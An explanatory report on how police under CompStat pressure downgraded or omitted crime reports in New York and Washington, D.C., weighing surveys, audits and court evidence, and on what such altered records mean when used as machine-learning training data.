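# CompStat manipulation and machine learning: training on records that the measured organisation can alter

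## What is CompStat, and how does a crime become training data?

CompStat is a police management system that the New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced in 1994. Senior officers meet regularly with local commanders, review the recent crime figures for each commander's area, and hold the commander responsible for them. The figures come from crime reports, most of which the commander's own staff write and check. The department has since used the same reports to train computer models. Everything these models learn about crime in the city therefore comes from reports written by people who looked better, or whose bosses looked better, when the reports showed less crime.

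A crime report is an operational record, which is a record that an organisation makes in the course of its work, such as a billing code or system log. A police precinct under CompStat is a measured organisation, because its superiors judge its performance by the records it keeps. A shaped record is one where the measured organisation's interests influence whether the record exists or what it contains.

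### How CompStat works

New York Police Commissioner William Bratton started CompStat, short for "compare statistics". Until then, the department's crime statistics had run three to six months behind, according to an expert report filed in *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al*, a police officer's lawsuit against the city. To close that gap, the department began compiling a "CompStat book", which gave the number of complaints (the department's term for written reports of crimes) and arrests for major felonies in the past week, the past month and the year to date. The book broke these counts down by precinct and by patrol borough, a group of precincts.

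*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) listed CompStat's four principles: accurate and timely intelligence about crime, rapid deployment of resources, effective tactics, and continuing follow-up that holds commanders to account. The pressure on the numbers comes from the follow-up. According to Allinson's (2012) review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, CompStat's managers set numerical targets for reducing crime and met every two weeks to review the latest data and assign credit or blame. In return, the original design gave commanders more resources and authority so that they could work out a strategy for local conditions.

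Smith and Purtell (2006), in *Managing Crime Counts*, compared the new role of crime data to that of vital signs in a hospital, which staff watch continuously and act on. The New York City Police Foundation funded the study, which reached conclusions favourable to the department. The comparison fits half of what CompStat does. A commander who uses burglary counts only to decide where to send patrols has good reason to want them to be accurate. But the same counts also affect how the commander fares at the next meeting, where a lower count helps even if it is false.

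Other departments copied the system quickly. In 2011 the Police Executive Research Forum, a membership body for police agencies, surveyed 326 of its members. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) reports that 79% of the 166 that replied used CompStat. Agencies that had adopted it may have been more likely to reply. Allinson gave a more cautious figure of at least a third of the 515 largest American departments. Washington's police adopted parts of the model from 2002.

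### The thousand-dollar line

The headline crime rate counts only certain serious offences, called index crimes. New York's list has seven: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and grand larceny of a motor vehicle. Larceny is theft without force or break-in. Under New York Penal Law's *Grand Larceny in the fourth degree* (2014), stealing property worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, which is a felony and an index crime. Stealing property worth $1,000 or less is normally petit larceny, a misdemeanour that is not counted in the index. Some thefts are grand larceny whatever the value, including the theft of a credit or debit card or of anything taken from the victim's person.

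The FBI once used a similar threshold of $50 in its national statistics. In the 1970s, investigators found that Washington's police were undervaluing stolen goods to keep thefts below it. The FBI then began counting all larcenies to remove the temptation, but CompStat still separated grand from petit larceny when Smith and Purtell wrote.

### One theft, from the kerb to the database

Smith and Purtell give an example that shows how much depends on how stolen property is valued. A visitor to the city puts her suitcase down at the kerb while she hails a taxi, and someone takes it. She will probably tell the police she was robbed, but nobody confronted her, so the offence is larceny. If the suitcase held two business suits bought two years ago, their value could be what she paid, what they would sell for today, or the amount she plans to claim from her insurer.

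She calls 911. The operator enters a description of the incident, a dispatcher sends a patrol car, and the officers radio back what they find. These steps leave a record separate from any crime report, which can later help anyone trying to check the police figures.

The officers' first chance to keep the crime out of the records is at the kerb, where they can fail to write a report. This is called non-recording, and department rules forbid it. NYPD's *Investigation and Report Writing* (2017), a text for police recruits, requires officers to fill in a complaint worksheet whenever they learn that someone has been the victim of a crime. They must do so even if the victim cannot identify the thief, does not want to prosecute, refuses to visit the station or has no receipts. Rules this specific suggest that officers had been using those excuses. A less obvious way to omit the crime is to record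 the suitcase as lost property. To prevent this, the rules require the officer to ask the victim whether she thinks the item was lost or stolen and to write down the grounds for the choice. She need not have seen anyone take it for it to count as stolen.

If the officers do write a report, they can still manipulate the record on the worksheet, a four-page form with a narrative section. The recruits' text includes a model narrative for grand larceny, in which the owner of a Lexus finds it on cement blocks without its wheels. The felony classification depends on one short sentence that values the tires and rims at more than $1,000. Similarly, the suitcase theft is recorded as an index crime if the officer writes $1,100, but not if the officer writes $900. Leaving out the debit card in the side pocket could also keep the theft from being recorded as an index crime. Recording an offence as less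 serious than the facts support is called downgrading, and at this stage an officer can do it by changing or omitting a few words.

The worksheet then goes to the desk officer, the supervisor at the station's front desk. Under the NYPD's *Patrol Guide* (2024), the desk officer checks the classification and signs the worksheet, and a clerk types it into Omniform, the department's computer system for complaints and arrests. The desk officer compares the typed version with the worksheet, makes any corrections and finalises the report. Afterwards the precinct's commanding officer reviews complaints and has corrections made "if necessary". The commanding officer is an obvious person to catch mistakes, but must also explain the precinct's grand larcenies at headquarters.

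Sources differ on when a complaint report gets its number. Under the NYPD's patrol rules, Omniform assigns one when the clerk enters the complaint. Deputy Chief Julie Morrill, speaking for the department's quality assurance staff at a City Council hearing, said the number is assigned later, when the report is finalised (citymeetings.nyc, *NYPD's process for tracking and ensuring timely processing of submitted reports*, 2024). If she is right, a complaint that someone starts and then abandons leaves no gap in the numbered series, although her auditors do look for complaints that remain unsigned after two or three days.

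The next step is to assign an offence code. A report can list up to ten crimes for one incident, but whoever decides which is the most serious determines how the incident counts in the weekly figures. The recruits' text gives the order of precedence, under which a robbery that ends in a killing counts as murder, and identity theft together with grand larceny counts as grand larceny.

Officers can change a finalised report by filing a revision to reclassify the crime, remove an offence or void the complaint, which means declaring that it should never have been written. Most of the permitted reasons are ordinary, such as an assault becoming a homicide when the victim dies, or a "stolen" car turning out to have been legally towed. A supervisor must check that the stated details justify a new classification. The revision form shows the old classification beside the new one, so it records any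 late downgrade. If an officer enters too low a value on the original worksheet, there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and someone would have to ask the victim to discover the discrepancy.

Auditors outside the precinct check some complaints. Morrill put the yearly total at 600,000 to 700,000, of which her staff look at more than 100,000. Most complaints therefore depend on checks by others, mainly the precinct's own supervisors.

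At the end of the week, the CompStat book either counts the suitcase report among the precinct's grand larcenies or leaves it out. The report stays in Omniform, which an audit by the New York City Comptroller described as a centralised store of arrests and complaints, available for statistical analysis across the department. It can then become part of a model's training data, including any changes people made to it beforehand.

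### Two laws about numbers under pressure

In 1976, almost two decades before CompStat, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Eterno and colleagues quote this rule, known as Campbell's law, as a reason to expect problems with New York's crime reports.

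Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Campbell's version fits the precinct better, since it is about people corrupting a number. Goodhart's fits the model, which is a collection of statistical regularities and relies on a regular link between a theft and its record. Both laws are reasons to investigate, but they don't give the size of the effect and would be just as true of a department where the damage was trivial.

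### How a model learns from records

A supervised model is a program that learns to answer a question from past cases that come with the answer. The label is that answer, and the features are the other facts the program receives about each case. For a model that sorts thefts into grand and petit larceny, the label would be the recorded offence, and the features might include the date, the precinct, the type of premises, the listed property and the words of the narrative. During training, an automatic procedure runs the program on thousands of these cases, called the training data, and adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Patternizr, which the NYPD built to link crimes by the same offender, is a supervised model trained on complaints.

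A model can do well on its training data by memorising it. Developers therefore hold back some examples, called test data, and measure how often the model gets those right. This is a sound check against memorising, but it doesn't show whether the records are accurate, because developers normally draw both sets from the same database and an answer counts as right if it matches the recorded label.

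Suppose the test data include 1,000 thefts of property worth more than $1,000, and precinct staff recorded 100 of them as petit larceny. Suppose also that those 100 share something that appears in the features, such as coming from the same two precincts. A model that has learned this pattern of misclassification can reproduce all 1,000 labels and score 100%, while a model that classifies every theft correctly disagrees with 100 labels and scores 90%. A developer who looks only at the scores picks the wrong model. Thefts that nobody recorded are in neither the training data nor the test data, so they don't affect either score.

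Often the alteration changes the features as well as the label. An officer who wants to record a theft as petit larceny enters its value as $900, so the value matches the offence. Only a comparison with an outside source, such as the victim's account, would then reveal the alteration.

### Error, enforcement and alteration

Police records contain different kinds of error, and the kind affects what a model learns. Some errors are honest, as when an officer misjudges the price of a suit or a clerk picks the wrong code. Some honest errors are closer to disagreements about the law. Smith and Purtell describe a person scratched by a thrown telephone. The department read the law as making this a felony assault because it involved an injury and an object, to the dismay of officers and prosecutors who thought a felony should involve at least a trip to the emergency room. An officer who records the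 incident as a misdemeanour may sincerely believe that it is one.

Bias in who is policed is a separate problem. Some offences, such as fare evasion and prostitution, enter the records only when police look for them. In the 1970s the NYPD changed its street-level drug enforcement because it feared that contact with dealers would corrupt patrol officers. Drug arrests fell sharply, and thousands of drug crimes disappeared from the statistics. Even if every remaining report was accurate, the reports together would have been a poor guide to where people were selling drugs, and a model trained on them would have learned where the police had been.

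The allegations about CompStat are that police deliberately recorded crimes as milder than they were, or not at all, to improve the precinct's figures. Honest errors can fall on either side of the thousand-dollar line and partly cancel out, but deliberate alteration under CompStat lowers the count of index crimes, and one would expect more of it where a commander is under more pressure. A single report seldom shows whether it was deliberately altered. An entry of $900 for two used suits might be a lie, a fair guess or exactly what the victim told the officer, so evidence of intent has to come from people who saw the reports being written or from patterns across many reports.

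## Were New York's crime figures manipulated, and by how much?

Police officers in New York falsified crime reports to lower the count, and the department's investigators have confirmed it in more than one command. Nobody knows what share of all reports they altered. The most useful figures come from audits of reports from 2009 and 2010, which suggest that the city undercounted felony assaults by roughly 4 or 5%. That estimate includes honest mistakes and leaves out crimes that no officer wrote down.

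### What retired officers reported

Much of the research comes from John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain who became a criminologist, and Eli Silverman, a professor emeritus at John Jay College of Criminal Justice. In 2008 they sent an anonymous questionnaire to all retired members of the Captains Endowment Association, which represents captains and higher ranks, and received 491 replies. In *NYPD's Compstat* (2010), they reported that managers felt significantly more pressure in the CompStat era, especially to lower index crime, and that this pressure helped explain unethical crime reporting.

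Of the 491 people who replied, 160 knew of changes to crime reports. Officers also change reports for good reasons, so the researchers asked how ethical the changes had been. *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D* states that 53.8% of the 160 called the changes highly unethical and another 23.8% called them moderately unethical. Together, that is about 124 people, or a quarter of everyone who replied. Adrian Schoolcraft's lawyers commissioned the expert report for his lawsuit against the city. It gives no response rate, which makes it hard to judge how well the 491 represent retired commanders.

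In 2012, the pair ran a second survey with Arvind Verma of Indiana University, this time including all ranks. They emailed 4,069 people in the NYPD's database of retirees, and 1,962 (48.2%) replied. After removing people who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable retirement year, they had 1,770 respondents. The main question was whether the retirees had "personal knowledge of any instances in which crime reports were changed" to make the numbers look better than they were.

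| Year of retirement | Number who answered | Knew of such changes | Knew of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 469 | 30.3% | 15.4% |
| 1994–2001 | 403 | 34.5% | 13.4% |
| 2002–2012 | 860 | 55.5% | 28.5% |

Answers to separate questions about refusing to take reports and about rewording them to downgrade a crime followed much the same trend. Three in ten of the officers who left before CompStat began already knew of altered reports, so CompStat did not introduce the practice. The expert report describes the latest level as roughly double that of the earlier periods, which is a slight overstatement, since the table shows it 1.6 to 1.8 times as high.

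Some of the rise may also come from the survey's instructions. Eterno and colleagues told anyone who retired in 1994 or later to consider only what happened from 1994 onwards. An officer who left in 1996 was answering for about two years, and one who left in 2010 for about sixteen, so later retirees had more chances to come across an altered report. It is fairer to compare the newest group with the oldest, who answered for their whole careers and still knew of fewer cases. But the older officers were recalling events from two or three decades earlier, and may have forgotten some.

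Eterno and colleagues acknowledge that "personal knowledge" could also include something a respondent had heard from a colleague. They think it very unlikely that several respondents were describing the same event, because the retirees had served in different decades and many different commands. Their reasoning is less convincing for the 860 most recent retirees, because the city has about 100 precincts, transit districts and housing police areas. Many of these retirees must have worked in the same places, and one notorious case could account for several answers.

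The sample could be biased in either direction. Everyone on the database had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, which suggests some loyalty to it, but officers with a grievance may have been keener to answer. The main limitation is that the survey counts officers rather than reports. Someone who knew of five altered reports may have handled thousands of accurate ones. The survey is therefore good evidence that many officers knew of the practice, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate for the crime records.

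The retirees also rated the pressure that supervisors put on precinct staff, from 1 to 10. The average rating for pressure to downgrade index crimes rose from 3.8 before CompStat to 4.2 in its early years and 5.6 among the latest retirees. The average for pressure to report crime accurately rose from 5.3 to 5.8, then fell back to 5.3. The latest retirees therefore remembered slightly more pressure to downgrade crimes than to record them correctly.

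In 2015 the city's lawyers tried to keep this evidence out of Schoolcraft's trial. The City of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Preclude Expert Testimony* likened the survey results to "a packet of anonymous letters". It also objected that the researchers had chosen their three periods after looking at the trends, as they acknowledged, and that Schoolcraft's side had withheld the individual retirement years. Both objections are fair, because the choice of periods can exaggerate a trend and the city could not test other groupings without those years. However, the divisions between periods match the start of CompStat and a change of mayor, which supports the researchers' choice. The lawyers also noted that the statistical model explained only 39% of the variation in answers, but that concerns the causes of manipulation and gives no reason to doubt the officers who said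 they knew of it.

### The 81st Precinct

Schoolcraft was a patrol officer in the 81st Precinct, in Bedford-Stuyvesant, Brooklyn, and secretly recorded the roll calls where supervisors gave instructions. According to his side's account in *Plaintiff's Rule 56 Statement*, he told the Internal Affairs Bureau on September 2, 2009 that his commander, Steven Mauriello, was pressing staff to downgrade or suppress crime reports. On October 7 he gave more detail to the Quality Assurance Division, which audits crime reports.

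Five days later he recorded a supervisor talking about a rise in robberies. The supervisor told officers that if a victim did not want to return to the station to see detectives, "then there is no 61 taken". A "61" is a complaint report, so the instruction broke the department's rules. On October 31, after Schoolcraft had gone home early saying he felt ill, police entered his apartment and had him taken to a hospital, which kept him on a psychiatric ward for six days.

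Schoolcraft was in a dispute with the precinct over a failing evaluation he had received that January, which he was appealing. But his motives don't change what the supervisor said on the recording. According to Silverman and Eterno, an internal report by the department's auditors, dated June 2010, confirmed nearly all of his allegations. The department did not publish the report, and the public learned of it only in 2012, when the reporter Graham Rayman obtained a copy.

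This is the strongest evidence of intent, because it combines a recorded instruction with a finding by the department against itself. It covers one precinct out of 76, though, and investigators looked there because an officer had complained. Other cases suggest that the 81st was not alone, without showing how common the practice was:

- Sergeant Robert Borrelli gave auditors 12 reports that he said showed deliberate downgrading. In one, a strangulation with a scarf appeared as a misdemeanour assault. ABC11's *Cmsr. Kelly speaks out on crime stats investigation* quotes Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly calling the allegations unsubstantiated, although the auditors agreed that four of the 12 reports had the wrong classification. Borrelli had picked the reports himself, so a third is no guide to the error rate elsewhere.
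- In 2015 the department disciplined 19 officers in the Bronx for underreporting crime, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD crime statistics are off by up 229 incidents month data show* (2015).
- In March 2025 it removed Captain Steven Hyland from command of a transit district in Queens. Internal investigators alleged that he had told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify valid complaints. The department confirmed that someone had intentionally misclassified a "handful" of reports, and said they made little difference to the district's totals, as described in Vital City's *Why the actual state of crime might be worse than initially trumpeted* (2026).

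### How officers lowered the count

Officers describe simple techniques, most of which need only a few words on a form. One retiree in the 2012 survey recalled larcenies being recorded as "lost property" and the value of stolen goods being lowered to below the grand larceny threshold. Another said a commander might "suggest" that a burglary was a criminal trespass. A third described a clear robbery that officers recorded as two misdemeanours, a larceny and an assault.

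Robert Zink, then treasurer of the patrol officers' union, gave a similar list in 2004. He added two more methods, recording a series of crimes as a single event and making reporting so unpleasant that victims give up. The second leaves very little for an auditor to find. The union had reasons to embarrass management, and Peter Vallone Jr., who chaired the City Council's public safety committee, said such charges tended to appear during contract negotiations. But in an anonymous survey eight years later, officers described many of the same methods.

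Some of these alterations also turned up in official paperwork. *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013) quotes two examples from an outside review of the department's audits. In one, a desk officer had scratched out the values of stolen items to bring the total below $1,000. In the other, a lost-property report described someone who "lost" belongings after an assault by several people, which looks much like a robbery.

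### What the audits found

The department had been auditing its crime reports since the late 1990s. Twice a year, according to The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say*, auditors arrived unannounced at each precinct, pulled 300 complaints and compared the handwritten reports with the official records. They also phoned some of the victims, one in five according to Smith and Purtell. A second unit checked whether the recorded offence matched the officer's narrative. Auditors also traced samples of radio calls to see whether responding officers had written a report when they should have.

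Smith and Purtell cite an internal memorandum covering 233,537 complaints that auditors reviewed between January 1999 and April 2005. The auditors reclassified 4,608 of them (2.0%) as more serious offences and 972 (0.4%) as less serious ones. The error rate had since fallen to 1.8%. Smith and Purtell took the low rate as a good sign, and it is one, but nearly five times as many of the errors the auditors corrected had understated a crime's seriousness as had overstated it.

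Manipulation would produce that imbalance, but it could also have other causes. The auditors applied the law more literally than many officers did. For instance, they valued stolen car headlights at replacement cost, which pushes thefts over the $1,000 threshold. Felonies also require more paperwork, so a tired officer might choose the less serious offence without thinking about CompStat.

The outside review began in January 2011, when Commissioner Kelly asked three former federal prosecutors to examine the auditing system. One of them, Robert Morvillo, died that year. The other two, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, finished the review, and the department released their 60-page report in July 2013. They worked from the department's own audits for 2009 to 2011 and did not draw a new sample of complaints. Morganteen (2013) pointed out that they had no power to compel testimony.

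Kelley and McCarthy called the audit programme "robust" but concluded that misclassification had an "appreciable effect" on some of the crime figures. The review applied the error rates in the audited samples to all complaints. It estimated that the city's total was missing 619 felony assaults in 2009, when the city recorded more than 16,000, and 782 in 2010, or about 4% and 5% of the recorded totals (DNAinfo, *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded*, 2013). Morganteen reported a shortfall of more than 2,000 grand larcenies in 2009.

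These shortfalls are consistent with the department misclassifying only 1.6% of cases in 2010, because index crimes make up a minority of complaints. Suppose officers write 100,000 complaints, of which 20,000 should count as index crimes, and they record 1,000 of those 20,000 as something less serious. An auditor would find an error rate of 1%, but the index count would be 5% too low.

The review also recalculated the change in each crime from 2009 to 2010:

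| Offence | Published change | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four corrections made the year look worse, but none turned a fall into a rise. The biggest relative difference was in felony assault, where the published increase was about half the corrected one.

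These estimates cover only what the audits could detect. Before a report reached the computer system, few controls stopped an officer from refusing to write it or a supervisor from altering the paperwork, according to the news article *Report finds NYPD crime statistics are* (2013). The radio-call checks could catch some missing reports, but not when a victim walked into a station and left without a report. Comparing a form with its typed copy could not reveal that the officer had undervalued the goods from the start. A call to the victim might reveal this, if the auditors phoned that victim and discussed the value.

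The auditors could rarely say why someone had made the errors they found. Kelley and McCarthy noted that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts although supervisors had to check every report. They suggested that the supervisors either were not checking properly or, in the worst case, were "complicit in the downgrading". Morganteen reported that the department did not track whether it disciplined those responsible, so its records could not show which explanation was right.

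The 4 or 5% is therefore a poor guide to the amount of deliberate manipulation. It includes honest mistakes and leaves out crimes that never reached the auditors, and nobody has measured how much either affects the figure.

### The case for the department

When the department appointed the review, it held that downgrading happened rarely, if ever. NBC New York's *NYPD Forms Crime Tracking Panel* quotes Kelly as saying "our goal is a misclassification rate of zero". He later said the department would adopt the review's recommendations.

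The department's best support came from Smith and Purtell, who compared its quality controls with those of eight other large police departments and judged New York's the most robust. Its auditors reported outside the precincts' chain of command, had the final say on classifications and sampled every precinct. Smith and Purtell also argued that where questionable reporting had occurred in recent years, the department itself had caught it and punished those involved. However, they relied on written procedures and conversations with senior officers, and did not watch an audit or test the sampling.

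Smith and Purtell ran one statistical test of their own. If officers were increasingly recording grand larcenies as petit larcenies, grand larceny's share of all larcenies should fall. Over eight years of monthly data, the share varied around an average of 34.7% with no clear trend, and it had risen in the most recent years. They concluded that the data were "inconsistent with any claim the NYPD today is 'downgrading' crime reports".

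That is too strong, because the test can detect a change in downgrading, but the share would have stayed flat if officers had downgraded the same proportion of thefts every year. Rising prices could also hide an increase in downgrading. The line between the two offences stayed at $1,000 while goods became more expensive and more people carried costly phones and music players, which should have moved more thefts into grand larceny. A flat share might mean that nothing was wrong, or that downgrading was cancelling out part of this rise.

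An earlier audit, by the New York State Comptroller in 2000, also favoured the department. The auditors planned to examine 25 precincts but stopped after 17 because they had found no significant misreporting, and they declared the CompStat data reliable. The audit is evidence that the system as a whole was reliable in the late 1990s, although a sample of precincts could easily miss a few bad ones. The audit also predates the period in which retired officers reported the most manipulation.

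Records kept outside the police department offer a more independent check. Patrick Langan and Matthew Durose of the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics compared New York's crime figures with a national survey in which households report whether they have been victims of crime. Smith and Purtell report that the two moved closely together, and more so after 1994. Police homicide counts also agreed well with the medical examiner's.

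The criminologist Franklin Zimring made a similar comparison in his book *The City That Became Safe* (2011). He checked police homicide figures against health records and police car theft figures against insurance data, and found that the independent counts fell much as the police figures did. This is the best evidence that New York became safer. It is weaker evidence about the altered reports, because a killing leaves a body and the owner of an insured car wants a police report for the claim. A commander has far more room to adjust the recorded value of stolen property or the seriousness of an assault.

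Writers at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, have defended CompStat mainly by pointing to its results. Eterno and colleagues list George Kelling and William Sousa's 2001 report for the institute among the works that credit the fall in crime almost entirely to the police, and object that such studies often rely on the police's own counts. An argument that relies on those counts can't show that they weren't manipulated.

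Eterno and Silverman, however, cite city health data that conflict with the police figures. The data showed emergency-room visits for assault rising from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial fall in assaults. Visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 to 514. The city's lawyers replied that the two experts could no longer produce the data and did not know how hospitals had defined an assault.

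The lawyers had the stronger argument. New York had more than 600 murders in 1999, most of them shootings, so 224 firearm visits can't be close to a full count of people shot. A change in which hospitals or patients the figures covered could explain much of the increase. *Our Most Recent Comments*, on a blog by Eterno and Silverman, also cites a steep rise in misdemeanours between 1996 and 2001 as a sign that police were recording serious crimes as misdemeanours. But misdemeanour counts depend heavily on enforcement, and a senior NYPD official told the Village Voice that new attention to domestic violence had probably increased reports of minor assaults.

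### A real fall with altered records

The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. Zimring's evidence concerns the fall in crime over two decades, while Schoolcraft's concerns whether officers wrote honest reports. Crime can fall a long way even if some officers slightly exaggerate the fall.

The department says that index crime fell by about 80% after 1990. Suppose that for every 100 index crimes in 1990 it later recorded 20. If officers had kept 5% of the later crimes out of the count, the true figure would be about 21 and the true fall 79%. For crime to have fallen by only 60%, they would have had to hide half of the later crimes, and there is no evidence of manipulation on nearly that scale.

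This calculation assumes that the 1990 count was complete. The 2012 survey suggests that it wasn't, which makes the distortion smaller still. The recording rate is the share of real crimes of a given kind that enter the records under the right heading, and a trend is wrong only to the extent that this rate changes. If police had missed 5% in both periods, the fall would be exactly 80%.

Over shorter periods, a small change in the recording rate matters much more, because crime itself changes by only a few per cent in most years. Vital City's analysis, by the retired NYPD deputy inspector John Hall, found that the department later revised upward all 95 of its monthly totals of major crime from 2018 to November 2025, by 2.7% on average and by 4.5% in 2025. For the second quarter of 2025, the department first announced a fall of 3.4%, which shrank to 0.5% after audits added more than 900 crimes,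 according to Lane (2026) in *Crime is mostly down in NYC, but the NYPD's audited stats often*.

These revisions alone are not evidence of fraud. Murder has the largest average revision, 13.5%, mainly because some victims die weeks after an attack that police first recorded as an assault. Medical records can also turn a misdemeanour assault into a felony. The department told Lane that its figures are meant to change as cases develop, and that hundreds of officials examine about 300,000 complaints as officers file them.

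The growth in revisions to subway crime, from about 2% a year before 2023 to 11% in 2025, is harder to explain. Hall suggests three possible reasons, all consistent with his data: auditors may have become stricter, officers new to the subway may be making more mistakes, or the kind of downgrading alleged against Hyland may be more widespread. The NYPD (2026) has announced the fewest murders on record for the first half of 2026, so serious violence appears to be falling whatever is happening to the subway figures.

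The error can also be small citywide but large in individual precincts. Newsday reported in 2004 that crime in the 50th Precinct had fallen by 26% in three years under one commander. His subordinates said he personally reviewed complaints two or three times to see whether he could downgrade them. In the ten weeks after he left, crime there rose by 11%. The police unions claimed that in the 10th Precinct a 7% decrease had turned into a 50% increase. Neither example proves how much anyone altered the figures, but both suggest that the error rate in some precincts was far above the city's average.

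An outsider with access to the reports and the victims could measure any manipulation, but the department has resisted giving outsiders that access. In 2005 Mark Pomerantz, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the city's commission on police corruption, asked to see the police department's crime reports. The department refused, Mayor Michael Bloomberg turned down his appeal, and Pomerantz resigned. In July 2026 Eterno was still calling for an outside auditor like those that check public companies' accounts. NYPD officials declined to discuss the idea with Lane.

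## Is New York a special case, and does pressure on the numbers cause it?

New York isn't a special case. In Washington, D.C., a police captain admitted to investigators that he had recorded crimes as less serious than they were, and he blamed pressure from his superiors. In England and Wales, inspectors found that police were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Some officers have given pressure on the numbers as their motive, but nobody has measured what share of the errors it explains.

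### The commander on leave

In May 2025, Washington's Metropolitan Police Department put Michael Pulliam, commander of its 3rd District, on leave over changes to crime data. He denied the allegations. FactCheck.org's *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* quotes Gregg Pemberton, chairman of the police union, describing a much wider practice. He said that when a victim reported a felony, a lieutenant or captain would "inevitably" turn up and direct officers to take a report for a lesser offence.

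Police in Washington had faced similar complaints for years. Human Rights Watch's *Capitol Offense* (2013) concluded that in many sexual assault cases the police had filed no incident report or had recorded a serious assault as something milder. WUSA9 later described a police report about a man who held a knife to his partner's neck. Officers had classified the incident as a misdemeanour "simple assault". Police sergeant Charlotte Djossou sued the department's leaders in 2020 over alleged misclassification. The two sides settled, and a judge dismissed the case on August 5, 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon.

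Six days later President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency and took temporary control of the department. He accused the city of publishing "Fake Crime numbers", and the White House cited Pulliam's suspension as evidence. Everyone who then investigated the figures was either taking part in the argument about whether the takeover was justified or trying to stay out of it.

### Two accounts of the same eight interviews

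Washington's nearest equivalent to New York's index is the daily crime report, a public count of nine serious offences. The report includes assault with a dangerous weapon but not endangerment with a firearm, a newer offence that covers recklessly firing a gun without hitting anyone. An officer who records a shooting as endangerment therefore keeps it out of the public count.

For *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee interviewed seven serving district commanders and the suspended one, and published extracts without names. One commander recalled reporting a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. An executive assistant chief responded, "You have an endangerment with a firearm," and the commander recorded it that way. Another commander recalled taking over a district and finding reports of people who had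 come home to an open door and a missing television. Officers had classified these as unlawful entry and theft, although the reports described burglaries.

Commanders also said that under the police chief, Pamela Smith, they attended five crime briefings a week, two in person and three by video, whereas earlier chiefs had held one. One commander called the briefings "an atonement for our sins". Another said that Smith had threatened, in front of everyone, to replace a colleague who couldn't control crime in their district. According to the testimony, Smith also required commanders to brief their superiors on certain offences before officers had classified them.

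Five days later the committee's Democrats drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. In their report, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff, 2025), one commander says "I haven't experienced that" about pressure to choose lesser offences, and another answers "no" when asked about indirect pressure to use the newer charges. A third points out that a district that hid crime would lose officers, because the chief would send them elsewhere. The commander who told the story about the shooting also says that a changed classification is not necessarily cause for alarm, since witnesses lie and video turns up later.

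The Democrats overstated their case when they wrote that the commanders "consistently" denied feeling pressure, because at least one plainly described it. But the Republicans' examples are also unclear. The shooting was an assault only if someone fired at a person, and it is unclear from the extract whether anyone did. One commander believed that officers would previously have recorded most endangerment cases as unlawful discharge of a gun, an even lesser offence. If so, the new heading mostly made the recorded offences more serious. The Democrats complained that the majority had withheld the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check how either side had chosen its quotations.

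Mayor Muriel Bowser said politics had driven the majority's findings, according to Fox News' *DOJ investigating DC crime stats after allegations of doctored reports*. A week later she asked the city's inspector general to investigate.

### Almost 6,000 reports and no charges

On December 15, 2025, Jeanine Pirro, Trump's appointee as US Attorney for the district, announced the result of her office's investigation. Her staff had reviewed almost 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges* quotes her conclusion that "a significant number of reports had been misclassified", which she said had made the crime figures look better than the reality. Fox News reported that she also said the department's conduct did not amount to a crime.

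The phrase "a significant number" doesn't give an error rate, but a leaked draft of the investigation includes a few counts, which Democratic staff cited in their rebuttal. The reviewers judged only six endangerment cases misclassified, and none of those should have been recorded as an assault with a dangerous weapon. They found ten cases recorded as aggravated assault that should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. These counts are small beside 6,000 reports and weaken the claim that commanders were hiding large numbers of armed assaults under those two headings. They don't cover thefts, burglaries, or armed assaults that officers recorded as simple assaults.

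The draft was firmer about motive. According to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, it attributed the misclassification mainly to "a culture of coercive fear that emanates from Pamela A. Smith". It also noted that witnesses had described reports being purposely downgraded years before she became chief.

### What internal affairs found

The department's own investigators produced the most specific evidence, in a 554-page report that they completed in the spring of 2026. The department has not released it, but reporters obtained copies. The Washington Times (2026) reported the counts for two officers:

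- Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences. He told investigators that he had made the changes for accuracy.
- Captain George Donigian had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence that does not appear in the daily crime report. He admitted labelling crimes as less severe than they were, and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff" at crime briefings.

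Donigian's admission makes his 360 reports much stronger evidence than Pulliam's 157, some or all of which could have been genuine corrections. Neither count shows what share of each officer's reports were wrong.

Investigators linked 19 officers to the misconduct, and 13 of them faced possible dismissal, including a former assistant chief and a former commander of the 2nd District. The 2nd District, which includes the White House and Embassy Row, used the "taking property" heading disproportionately often, followed closely by the 5th District. Investigators said officers in the 7th District frequently misclassified burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon. A lieutenant who had worked there told them that "everyone knew" the district was "cooking the books".

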